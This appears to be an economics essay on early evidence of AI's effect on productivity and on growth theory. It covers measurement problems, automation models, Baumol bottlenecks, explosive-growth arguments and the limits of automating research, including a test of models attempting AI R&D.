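*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) does find an effect of AI in industry data on output, inputs and workers. In its main model, AI raises productivity, letting industries produce the same output with fewer inputs. This result is weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread in each industry. The model also associates AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, whereas other evidence suggests that firms exposed to AI are hiring fewer young people.

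According to the business coaching company Vistage, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much time generative AI saves them and averaged the answers by industry. They found that these averages were linked to how far each industry's productivity growth had departed from its earlier trend. Allowing for earlier trends is important because productivity in software and finance was growing quickly before anyone used a chatbot. But an industry can beat its trend for many reasons, and workers' estimates of their time savings can be badly wrong.

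Cakir Melek and Miller also find that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But when they calculated how much each industry contributed to the national pickup, a small group of industries produced most of the gain, and AI adoption explained little of the differences in their contributions. This second result is more relevant to the national growth rate, because a correlation across industries can be strong even when the total effect is tiny.

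Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the differences between the groups had been fairly stable over time. If AI were responsible, they should have widened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship across the economy, despite gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

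Changes in who works can also raise average productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from low-productivity industries such as farming and construction, and to a sharp fall in temporary jobs. Suppose workers who produce half the average per hour account for 1 percent of all hours, and then leave. Hours fall by 1 percent and output by half a percent, so measured productivity rises by about half a percent even though the remaining workers produce no more than before. BLS's main figure excludes farms, so the loss of farm workers doesn't affect it.

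American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had raised productivity by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If they are right, AI accounts for at most about an eighth of the pickup.

### Why the gains may come late

Earlier technologies took a long time to affect productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not transform factory productivity until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

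Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up around 1995, roughly 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer.

In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation they called the productivity J-curve. Firms have to redesign their work, retrain people and build new software before a technology makes them more productive. This is an investment, but the national accounts record much of it as ordinary cost and don't count the assets it creates as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises steeply, like a J.

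For example, a firm of 100 people might produce 100 units a year. If it assigns four of them to reorganise the business around AI, output falls to 96 and measured productivity falls by 4 percent. When the work is finished, the four return to their old jobs and everyone produces 10 percent more than before the reorganisation. Output rises from 96 to 110, so measured productivity rises by almost 15 percent, although the real improvement is 10 percent.

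For a whole economy, the error in measured TFP growth is approximately

hidden capital's share of income × its growth − hidden investment's share of output × its growth.

National statistics understate progress early on, when hidden investment grows faster than the stock of hidden capital. They overstate it later, when the stock is large and investment levels off. If firms spend a steady share of output on reorganising, the drag on measured growth disappears even though the spending continues.

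The J-curve would have to be very large to hide an AI boom today. Unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 1 percent of GDP every year, or some $300 billion, to hide one percentage point of annual growth. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, puts all business spending on generative AI at $30 to $40 billion in 2025. Firms may spend several times as much on reorganising as on the technology, but an annual increase of $300 billion is hard to reconcile with their shallow use of AI. Measured productivity growth has also risen since 2019, whereas the theory predicts a dip, although other causes may have masked a small dip.

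Estimates of the delay for AI are mostly guesses based on history. If AI took as long as the personal computer, the pickup would start around 2036. Messer, who runs an AI company and so has an interest in the answer, expects it to take five to eight years because each new technology spreads faster than the last. Counted from ChatGPT's release, that would be between late 2027 and late 2030. AI has an advantage over earlier technologies because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. But a 2024 St. Louis Fed study, cited by World Commerce Review, found that generative AI was spreading through workplaces only about as fast as the computer had.

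If the shorter timetable is right, American productivity growth would stay near 2 percent or dip below it while firms reorganise, then speed up before 2030. The productivity gap between information, finance and professional services on one side and construction and hospitality on the other should widen first. If it has not widened by 2030, the argument for a short delay will look weak.

A delay is not evidence of how large the eventual gain will be. Even a full repeat of the computer boom, with productivity growth of 3.3 percent a year, would fall short of the 3.7 percent needed. A delay also makes it harder for GDP growth to average 4 percent over ten years. If hours stay flat and productivity grows by 2.4 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, productivity would then have to grow by 5.1 percent a year from 2031 to 2036 to reach that average.

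### What GDP misses

GDP values most services at the price people pay, so it largely misses the benefit of free ones. About half of Americans used generative AI outside work by November 2025, according to Gowder, many of them for free. If someone replaces a paid translator with a free chatbot, GDP can fall even though that person is better off. People who could never afford a tutor or a lawyer may gain the most from free chatbots, but almost none of that benefit appears in GDP.

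Quality gains cause a similar problem. If a subscription costs the same as last year but the AI model behind it can do much more, real output has risen, and statisticians should record a fall in price. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians infer output from revenue in many services, so they can mistake a fall in price for a fall in output. AI prices are particularly difficult to compare because a better model may cost more per word but need fewer words to finish a task.

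The possible error in measured GDP growth is still modest. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Suppose households and foreign customers spend 0.2 percent of GDP on AI services, and each year the same money buys three times as much service as the year before. If price statistics missed all of that improvement, measured GDP growth would be too low by about a quarter of a percentage point. The error would be larger if spending on AI rose.

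Carpinelli and colleagues point out that statisticians may also wrongly record some AI servers as everyday business costs instead of investment, which would make GDP too low. But GDP doesn't subtract the value of equipment that wears out. If $500 billion worth of servers last five years, companies must spend $100 billion a year to keep the same capacity, and the American-made part of that spending all counts as output. Because AI chips become obsolete quickly, GDP overstates the gains from this boom more than it would for a boom in railways or housing.

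GDP already missed some benefits before AI, such as those from free search engines and online maps, and these affect the growth rate only if they keep getting larger. To close the smallest American shortfall of 1.3 percentage points, the benefits missing from GDP would have to increase by about $400 billion every year. People would then be much better off than the statistics show, but governments cannot tax a free service, so these gains would do little to stabilise public debt.

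## Growth theory: replacing labour with machines

The AI in use so far mostly helps people with part of their work. Predictions of 10 to 20 percent growth assume that machines will replace people in most jobs and that firms can build as many of these machines as they can pay for. Standard growth models allow for growth that fast, but in these models full automation adds little to growth without heavy investment, and a small amount of work that only people can do may limit total output.

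### The Solow model

Most economists start from a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. It combines a production function, such as the Cobb-Douglas function, with a simple rule for how capital builds up. Each year people save part of their income, firms turn the savings into new equipment and buildings, and some of the old capital wears out. In growth rates,

growth of capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate.

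Suppose an economy saves 25 percent of its output, has capital worth three years of output, and loses 5 percent of that capital each year. Its capital grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent. With a fixed workforce, fixed technology and a capital share of one third, output grows by only 1.1 percent. Output per unit of capital therefore falls, and the next year's savings add a smaller percentage to the capital stock. Growth eventually stops when capital is worth five years of output, because all saving then goes into replacing what wears out. Output is then 29 percent higher than at the start.

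In the Solow model, adding capital brings diminishing returns. Ten office workers gain a lot from their first ten computers and very little from another ten. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both capital and workers doubles output. Nobody can manufacture workers, so lasting growth has to come from a growing workforce or better technology.

### Full automation

If machines can do every job, each new machine is also a new worker. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, and diminishing returns disappear. Output grows as fast as capital:

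GDP growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate.

In *The implications of automation for economic growth and the labor share*, the economist Klaus Prettner shows that growth can then continue forever without technological progress. With the figures above, a fully automated economy grows by only 3.3 percent a year, too little to stabilise American debt. But if people save 30 percent of their income and a year's output equals two thirds of the capital stock, annual growth is 0.30 × 2/3 − 0.05, or 15 percent.

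The American economy today is much closer to the slow case. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an investment rate of 20 percent, capital worth 2.5 years of output and depreciation of 5 percent. Those figures give growth of 3 percent a year, which is already the growth rate of the paper's model economy, where the population grows by 1 percent a year. At these ratios, full automation would not change the growth rate, but growth would no longer depend on more workers or better technology.

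The table shows what percentage of its output a fully automated economy would have to save, with depreciation of 5 percent.

| Growth (percent a year) | Capital worth three years of output | Capital worth 18 months of output | Capital worth one year of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 23 | 15 |
| 20 | 75 | 38 | 25 |

Cheaper machines are the most plausible way to move from the first column to the last. A robot that does $50,000 worth of work a year produces a third of its price annually if it costs $150,000, and its full price if it costs $50,000. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe output per unit of capital as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, growth speeds up.

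If machines improved by 3.6 percent a year after full automation, growth in the slow case would start at about 7 percent and reach 10.5 percent ten years later. The 3.6 percent figure matches Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people each year in American business.

Fast depreciation lowers growth. AI servers last about five years, so they lose roughly 20 percent of their value a year. If all capital wore out that quickly, growth in the 15 percent case would fall to zero. The rents that advanced chips now earn would more than make up for the wear, but they are high because chips are scarce.

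Full automation would also raise interest rates, because lenders could buy machines instead of government bonds. All income would go to capital. In the 15 percent case, annual output would equal two thirds of the capital stock, so owners would earn a return of about 62 percent a year after depreciation. Bonds are safer and could pay less, but their yield would probably still exceed the growth rate.

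### When some tasks still need people

Full automation is an extreme case. Suppose instead that tasks accounting for a share *m* of all costs become free, and the workers and equipment that used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Output is then multiplied by

(1 − m)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below one.

When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. If tasks that make up 30 percent of costs become free, each unit of output needs only 70 percent as many workers and as much equipment, so the same resources can produce 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much. When σ is 0.5, the multiplier is 1/0.7², or 2.04, because firms can also use more of the free tasks in place of the others. Spread over ten years, these gains equal growth of 3.6 percent a year with σ at zero and 7.4 percent with σ at 0.5,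 on top of growth from other sources.

The next table gives the percentage of the economy's work, measured by cost, that would have to become free within ten years, assuming growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year.

| Growth (percent a year) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 53 | 41 | 31 |
| 20 | 80 | 68 | 56 |

If investment responded as it usually does, the shares needed for 4 to 5 percent growth would fall by about a third. They would still be large compared with Acemoglu's estimate that AI would be worth using for work that makes up 4.6 percent of GDP, and he expected AI to make that work cheaper, not free. The gain is also a one-time rise in the level of output, so growth slows again unless machines keep taking over more tasks.

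How much GDP rises depends heavily on what the replaced workers do next. In one calculation by Jones and Tonetti, AI performs a third of the economy's work, roughly all cognitive labour, with unlimited productivity, and the people who used to do that work produce nothing else. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by 78 percent. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the gain in the first years would probably be closer to the lower figure.

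### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did when the piece was written. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As such services take up a growing share of spending, overall growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that even with very rapid automation, growth may be limited by the work that remains hard to improve.

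For example, suppose half of all spending goes to goods whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year and half to services where it rises by 1 percent. The economy initially grows by 5.5 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the goods become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 29 percent after 20 years, and growth falls to 3.6 percent. After 50 years, growth is 1.9 percent, even though productivity in the goods industries is still rising by 10 percent a year.

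Computers have followed this pattern since 2000. Jones and Tonetti find that payments for the use of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of American business income during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously over the same decades, and a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s.

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links." To study how automation affected past growth, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Output per person grew by only about 2 percent a year over that period, so automating a large share of tasks does not by itself produce rapid growth.

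Historically, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In this framework, if labour's share of income is stable and people improve little at the tasks they still do, output per hour grows by roughly that percentage divided by (1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, productivity growth of 4 to 5 percent would require machines to take over about 3 to 3.5 percent each year, roughly twice the historical pace. Jones and Tonetti find rates of 3.2 percent for the software industry and 4.2 percent for computer makers, so the whole economy would have to automate about as quickly as its most technical industries have.

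ChatGPT's estimates are a weak basis for this. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' yearly advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures, both with some feedback from automated research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth of GDP per person reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard these scenarios as extremes. The fast one already looks too fast, since American GDP grew by only 2.3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

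These results come from a March 2026 draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. They issued a new version in November. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor, cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 for the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly on the view that machines will take over work sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

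According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, bottlenecks are also the main reason economists and AI developers disagree about growth. Jones is not sceptical about AI. He has been on leave from Stanford and working for Anthropic since June 2026, according to a disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of one of his essays. In that essay, written before he joined Anthropic, he suggests that growth could exceed 5 percent a year once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, but he thinks this could take decades.

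### How fast automation could spread

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to explode, but they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast. They think double-digit growth would require several things at once: much faster research, rapid automation across the whole economy, continued spending on what machines produce, buyers and investors for the extra output, and no destructive cyberattacks.

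Growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. With an elasticity of 0.6, making 30 percent of the economy's work free multiplies output by about 2.5. This adds 20 percent a year to output if the automation takes five years, and less than 5 percent a year if it takes twenty.

The best-known case for rapid growth comes from a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI. They point out that an economy can use its output to buy more AI workers, which it cannot do with people. A company can copy a trained model almost at once and needs only more chips and electricity to run the copies. The effective workforce could therefore grow by tens of percent a year. They also expect increasing returns, meaning that doubling workers and machines would more than double output, because a larger workforce produces more inventions as well as more goods.

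Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that world growth sped up over the past 10,000 years because higher output supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop stopped when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restart it, because chip production need not slow as people get richer.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls their review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods.

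Simulations with Epoch AI's GATE model suggest that bottlenecks may matter less than sceptics think. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report growth above 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Even when they prevent replaced workers from changing tasks and add other obstacles, the world economy grows by 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks. But the model leaves out robotics and the time firms take to adopt new technology, two of the main reasons to expect slow automation. With its standard settings, it also predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

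*AGI Scenarios*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, gives a theoretical reason why growth might take off before machines can do everything. As machines take over more tasks, workers move into the remaining ones. If a twentieth of tasks still need people and the whole workforce moves to them, each has 20 times as many workers as before. Beyond some threshold, labour is no longer scarce enough to limit growth. This works only if people can learn the remaining jobs, and some, such as surgery, take years to learn.

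Much of the remaining work is physical, so it requires robots. Jones and Tonetti give examples of jobs that will likely need people for decades, such as rewiring an old building and caring for a confused patient with dementia at night. If a robot that could do such work cost $30,000, price would not be a serious obstacle. Replacing roughly half the American workforce one for one would take 80 million robots and cost $2.4 trillion, or about 8 percent of a year's GDP. If factories made a million in the first year and doubled production every year, their total output would reach 80 million during the seventh year. Nobody sells a robot that capable today, and factories would also need enough motors, batteries and sensors to keep doubling production.

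Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation would eventually happen even without a sudden advance in AI. As long as machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will one day make the machines cheaper than people. That may be right about the long run, but if wages rise by 1 or 2 percent a year, an expensive robot would take a long time to become cheaper than a worker.

### Human services and scarce resources

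People may also choose to spend money on things machines cannot provide. Korinek suggests that some work, such as childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, will stay human because customers care who does it. GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. If half of all spending goes to human services whose output does not grow, and everything else grows by 15 percent, GDP grows by 7.5 percent. If the share is 70 percent, GDP grows by 4.5 percent. People tend to spend a larger share on services as they get richer, and Baumol's cost disease would raise that share further.

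Optimists can reply that people often switch to cheaper substitutes for human services. A string quartet still needs four musicians, but millions of people can listen to a recording instead of paying for a concert. Trammell and Korinek also note that people kept spending money on horses for sport and leisure after cars replaced them for transport, but this spending adds little to total output. Whether human services become a small luxury or most of the economy depends on future tastes and prices, which growth theory cannot predict.

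Fast growth is possible even if consumer goods keep needing labour, because machines could still build other machines. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machine production is fully automated but consumer goods production still follows the Cobb-Douglas formula. With a capital share of one third, 15 percent growth in capital then raises consumption by 5 percent a year. If investment is 30 percent of GDP, total GDP grows by about 8 percent. They treat this as a special case because it requires workers in consumer industries to keep exactly the same share of income.

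Land, minerals and energy could also limit growth. They account for less than 5 percent of income today, and that share has not risen noticeably. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. Trammell and Korinek therefore doubt that resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future. If natural resources kept a fixed 5 percent share of income, long-run growth under full automation would equal TFP growth divided by 0.05. With TFP growth of 1 percent, the economy would grow 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy with a capital share of one third and a flat workforce.

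But an economy that saved 25 percent of output and started with capital worth three years of output would need more than a century to approach the long-run growth rate of 20 percent. Its growth rate would be about 4.2 percent in the first year of full automation and 4.8 percent after ten years. Rapid growth within a decade would therefore require cheaper machines or much more saving.

### Buyers and investors

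*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford's argument that an economy based on mass production must decline if automation takes away most people's wages, because nobody would be left to buy the products.

Suppose workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners of capital spend half of theirs. If workers receive 60 percent of national income, total saving is 23 percent of national income. If the workers' share falls to 30 percent, total saving rises to 36.5 percent. If firms are willing to invest all of that, the economy grows faster. In a fully automated economy where a year's output equals two thirds of the capital stock, growth would be about 19 percent. But if firms want to invest only 25 percent of national income, they cannot sell everything they produce and will cut production, unless lower interest rates or government spending make up the difference.

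Under full automation, firms would have good reason to invest because they could earn high returns by building more machines. The risk of weak demand is greater during the transition, when many people have lost their wages but bottlenecks still keep the return on new machines low. Governments can support demand by taxing the owners of capital and giving the money to people who will spend it, but this reduces the saving that rapid growth depends on.

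It is unclear whether saving would rise. Wage earners save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving. But retired people own much of the capital, and they tend to spend their wealth instead of adding to it. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, in which growth takes the higher or lower rate depending on how saving responds.

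Trammell and Korinek are more confident about the long run. If machines keep improving, the return on capital eventually becomes so high that, in the standard model of saving, people cannot cut their saving quickly enough to stop growth from speeding up. Growth may not speed up if people become less and less willing to postpone spending as they get richer.

### Cyberattacks

Bottlenecks slow growth and also make an economy vulnerable. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that damage to a single weak link can be very costly, for instance if someone uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. If an attack on payments stopped all production for a week, the economy would lose about 1.9 percent of a year's output, roughly a normal year's growth.

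Most of that loss would be temporary, because production would recover once payments worked again. Attacks would lower growth by one percentage point a year for ten years only if the damage from them increased by about 1 percent of GDP every year, reaching roughly 10 percent by the end. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Fear of attacks might do more lasting harm if it led banks, hospitals and power companies to refuse to let AI run their systems, because those industries would then automate more slowly.

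## Automating research

Automating existing work raises growth only while the automation continues. Automating research could have a more lasting effect, because one discovery can raise productivity across the whole economy and machines that do research could keep making discoveries. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an AI transformation but might not cause one unless machines also take over production. How much automated research would add to growth depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns.

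### How research effort turns into growth

Economists relate research to growth with an idea production function. A simple version is

g = ν × R / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the current level of technology and ν is a constant. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. Further progress gets harder as technology advances, and β measures how much harder. A more general version gives R an exponent below one, because teams working at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

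Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research effort had increased more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet TFP was growing no faster. They estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy, so research effort has to grow about 3.1 percent for each percent of TFP growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar figure of 2.86, based on the same study.

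Long-run TFP growth therefore equals the growth rate of research effort divided by 3.1. If effort grows by 25 percent a year, TFP growth tends towards about 8 percent (7.5 with exact compounding). With a flat workforce and normal investment, GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent requires TFP growth of 2.7 to 3.3 percent, which in turn requires research effort to grow by 8 to 10 percent a year. GDP growth of 10 to 20 percent would require effort to grow by roughly 20 to 40 percent a year.

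TFP growth approaches its long-run rate gradually. If it starts at 1 percent and research effort suddenly begins to grow by 25 percent a year, TFP growth reaches 2.4 percent after five years, 4.4 percent after ten and 7 percent after twenty. It averages 2.5 percent over the first ten years, slightly too low for GDP growth of 4 percent.

AI might instead cause a sudden jump in research effort. In the table's scenarios, effort jumps to a multiple of its old path and then grows at its old rate. TFP growth again starts at 1 percent, firms use new ideas immediately, and GDP would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

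| Research effort (old path = 1) | TFP gain after ten years (percent) | TFP gain in the long run (percent) | GDP growth over the ten years (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 43 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 21 | 56 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 48 | 110 | 8.2 |

Sustained growth of 4 to 5 percent would require research effort in every field to triple or quadruple immediately. Even then the boost would fade, because a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Europe would share in the gains even if American laboratories made most of the discoveries, because ideas cross borders, but European firms might be slower to use them.

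### When growth feeds on itself

Until now, research effort has depended mainly on people. A richer economy can spend more on research, but researchers' pay rises too, so much of the extra money goes to higher salaries. If machines do the research, extra output can be spent on more machines, and better technology makes each machine more productive. More ideas lead to more output and computing power, which allow more research.

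Suppose a 1 percent improvement in technology (A) raises research effort (R) by *s* percent. R is then proportional to A^s, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(s − β). If *s* is smaller than β, growth slows as technology improves, unless effort also rises for some other reason. If *s* is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and growth accelerates without limit.

That condition is hard to meet with β at 3.1. If an economy spends a fixed share of its output on machine researchers, *s* is the long-run percentage increase in output from 1 percent more TFP. In the Cobb-Douglas model, *s* equals 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is capital's share of income. That share is about a third today, so *s* is 1.5, less than half the required value. For *s* to exceed 3.1, capital's share would have to rise above 68 percent, so machines would have to take over a large part of production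 as well as research.

The condition may be easier to meet in some fields. Bloom and colleagues found that research on computer chips needed to grow by only about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent improvement in chip density. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

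Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so in combination. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research enough to produce a further 0.8 percent. That leads to another 0.64 percent, and so on, until the improvements die out with software about 5 percent better. Suppose all other technology has a weaker loop, in which a 1 percent improvement leads to a further 0.3 percent. If a 1 percent improvement in either also produces a 0.4 percent improvement in the other, the improvements no longer die out.

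In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research tasks in other sectors. Simulated growth reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite, within six years. In reality, some physical limit would prevent this. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation moves through the remaining tasks fast enough.

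The 5 percent requirement is modest, but fully automating software research would be difficult. If people still had to choose the experiments or check the results, their time would limit the speed of the feedback loop. The six-year figure also depends on recent trends in AI progress continuing, and those trends relied on rapidly growing spending on chips.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the non-profit research group Forethought gives rough odds that progress would keep accelerating after such automation: about 50 percent for the software loop by itself, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements about AI's abilities, and GDP could still grow slowly if the rest of the economy couldn't use those abilities.

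### The long acceleration of world growth

There is some historical evidence that growth can feed on itself. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that every person has the same chance of having a useful idea and that technology determines how many people the world can feed. A larger population then produces more ideas, which allow it to grow faster. Kremer found that the population growth rate had risen with population size for most of human history.

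He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By around 1500, the Old World, which had by far the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen.

In his 2021 report, Davidson suggests that AI could restart this feedback loop. He also notes that world growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, and thinks another tenfold increase, to 30 percent, should not be ruled out. In a review of the report, the economist Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, it has already risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning 300 percent would be possible. He thinks the record shows only that growth can rise by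 about three percentage points.

A rise of three percentage points would take growth in the rich economies from 2 percent to 5. But the historical increase took generations, so it is weak evidence that anything similar could happen within ten or fifteen years.

Jones considers growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely. After 25 years at that rate, people would be about 700 times as rich as today. Americans now have roughly 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation, so that gain would be several times larger than the gain in all of history so far. New technology would also make existing airports, factories and skills worthless every few years, and their owners would fight to stop the technology.

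Davidson conceded that the criticism made him rely less on the ratio, but he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent. He also suggested that the world could become much richer without new inventions. World income averages about $10,000 per person, and some people consume more than $1 million a year. If everyone could live like them, the world economy would be 100 times as large, which is what 18 years of 30 percent growth would produce. However, much of what millionaires buy is well-located land and other people's time, which AI cannot multiply.

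### Experiments, trials and computing power

In the idea production function, research effort is a single quantity, but real research combines thinking with physical work. Jones gives the example of an AI that, however fast it reasons, has to wait for people to build a larger particle collider before it can choose between its theories.

Medicine has the same problem. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of patient trials. If AI made all the other work instantaneous, the drug would still take six years, because researchers have to see whether patients get better and whether side effects appear later. New drugs could arrive more often if AI found more good candidates and companies tested them in parallel, but hospitals would then need more patients and staff for trials, and regulators would have more applications to review.

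The formula for free tasks in ordinary production also applies to research. If research tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, AI would have to make 67 percent of research work free to triple research effort, and 75 percent to quadruple it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, these shares fall to 42 and 50 percent, because researchers can partly make up for a missing experiment with more analysis or simulation. In either case, AI would have to do far more than write code and papers.

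AI research needs less physical work than research in most fields, but its experiments need computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses how much faster AI would improve if its developers worked faster. Redwood guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if they worked about five times as fast. It interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring them to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implies about 40 times, since the company says that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observes.

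These estimates differ widely, but in all of them a large increase in researchers' speed produces a much smaller increase in the pace of progress, because faster researchers soon have more ideas than chips to test them on.

Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That is far faster than the 25 percent annual growth in research effort that would eventually bring TFP growth of about 8 percent. But customers use much of this capacity, and more chips do little for a materials laboratory that is waiting for a furnace.

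### Why the effect by 2030 may be small

Korinek and colleagues include research in their model of AI's effect on the American economy up to 2030, but research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in all their scenarios. They assume research spending is the same share of GDP as it would be without AI, so AI raises research effort only by making the economy larger.

If AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, research effort also becomes 5 percent larger, and total factor productivity growth of 1 percent a year rises to at most 1.05 percent. In the most extreme scenario, GDP and research effort are about 32 percent higher in 2030 than they would have been without AI. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but the stock is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030 because the extra research has had just a few years to take effect.

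They say this result is probably a lower bound. New ideas in the model make people more productive but don't help machines take over more tasks, so the model lacks the feedback loop that causes explosive growth. Korinek is also one of the four economists who built the network model, and the two papers reach such different results mainly because only the network model includes this loop.

The small figure also leaves out some of what automated research might contribute. The scenarios already include an assumed rate of AI improvement, part of which may come from AI doing AI research. That part is counted as savings on ordinary work instead of as new ideas, so adding a large separate bonus for self-improving AI would count it twice.

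### What AI research has achieved so far

AI's most impressive results are in mathematics, where it has solved some long-standing open problems. These results have almost no direct effect on TFP, because very little business activity depends on whether a particular theorem is true, but they show that AI can find ideas that the best human researchers had missed for decades. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a proof requires no laboratory and a computer can check it. If AI became as good at theory in chemistry or biology, experiments would be an even larger share of the remaining work.

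AI has done less well at inventing new ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. After adjusting for how much GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training, Owen and Bye credit it with 15 percent of the human method's gain, which the model apparently achieved by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

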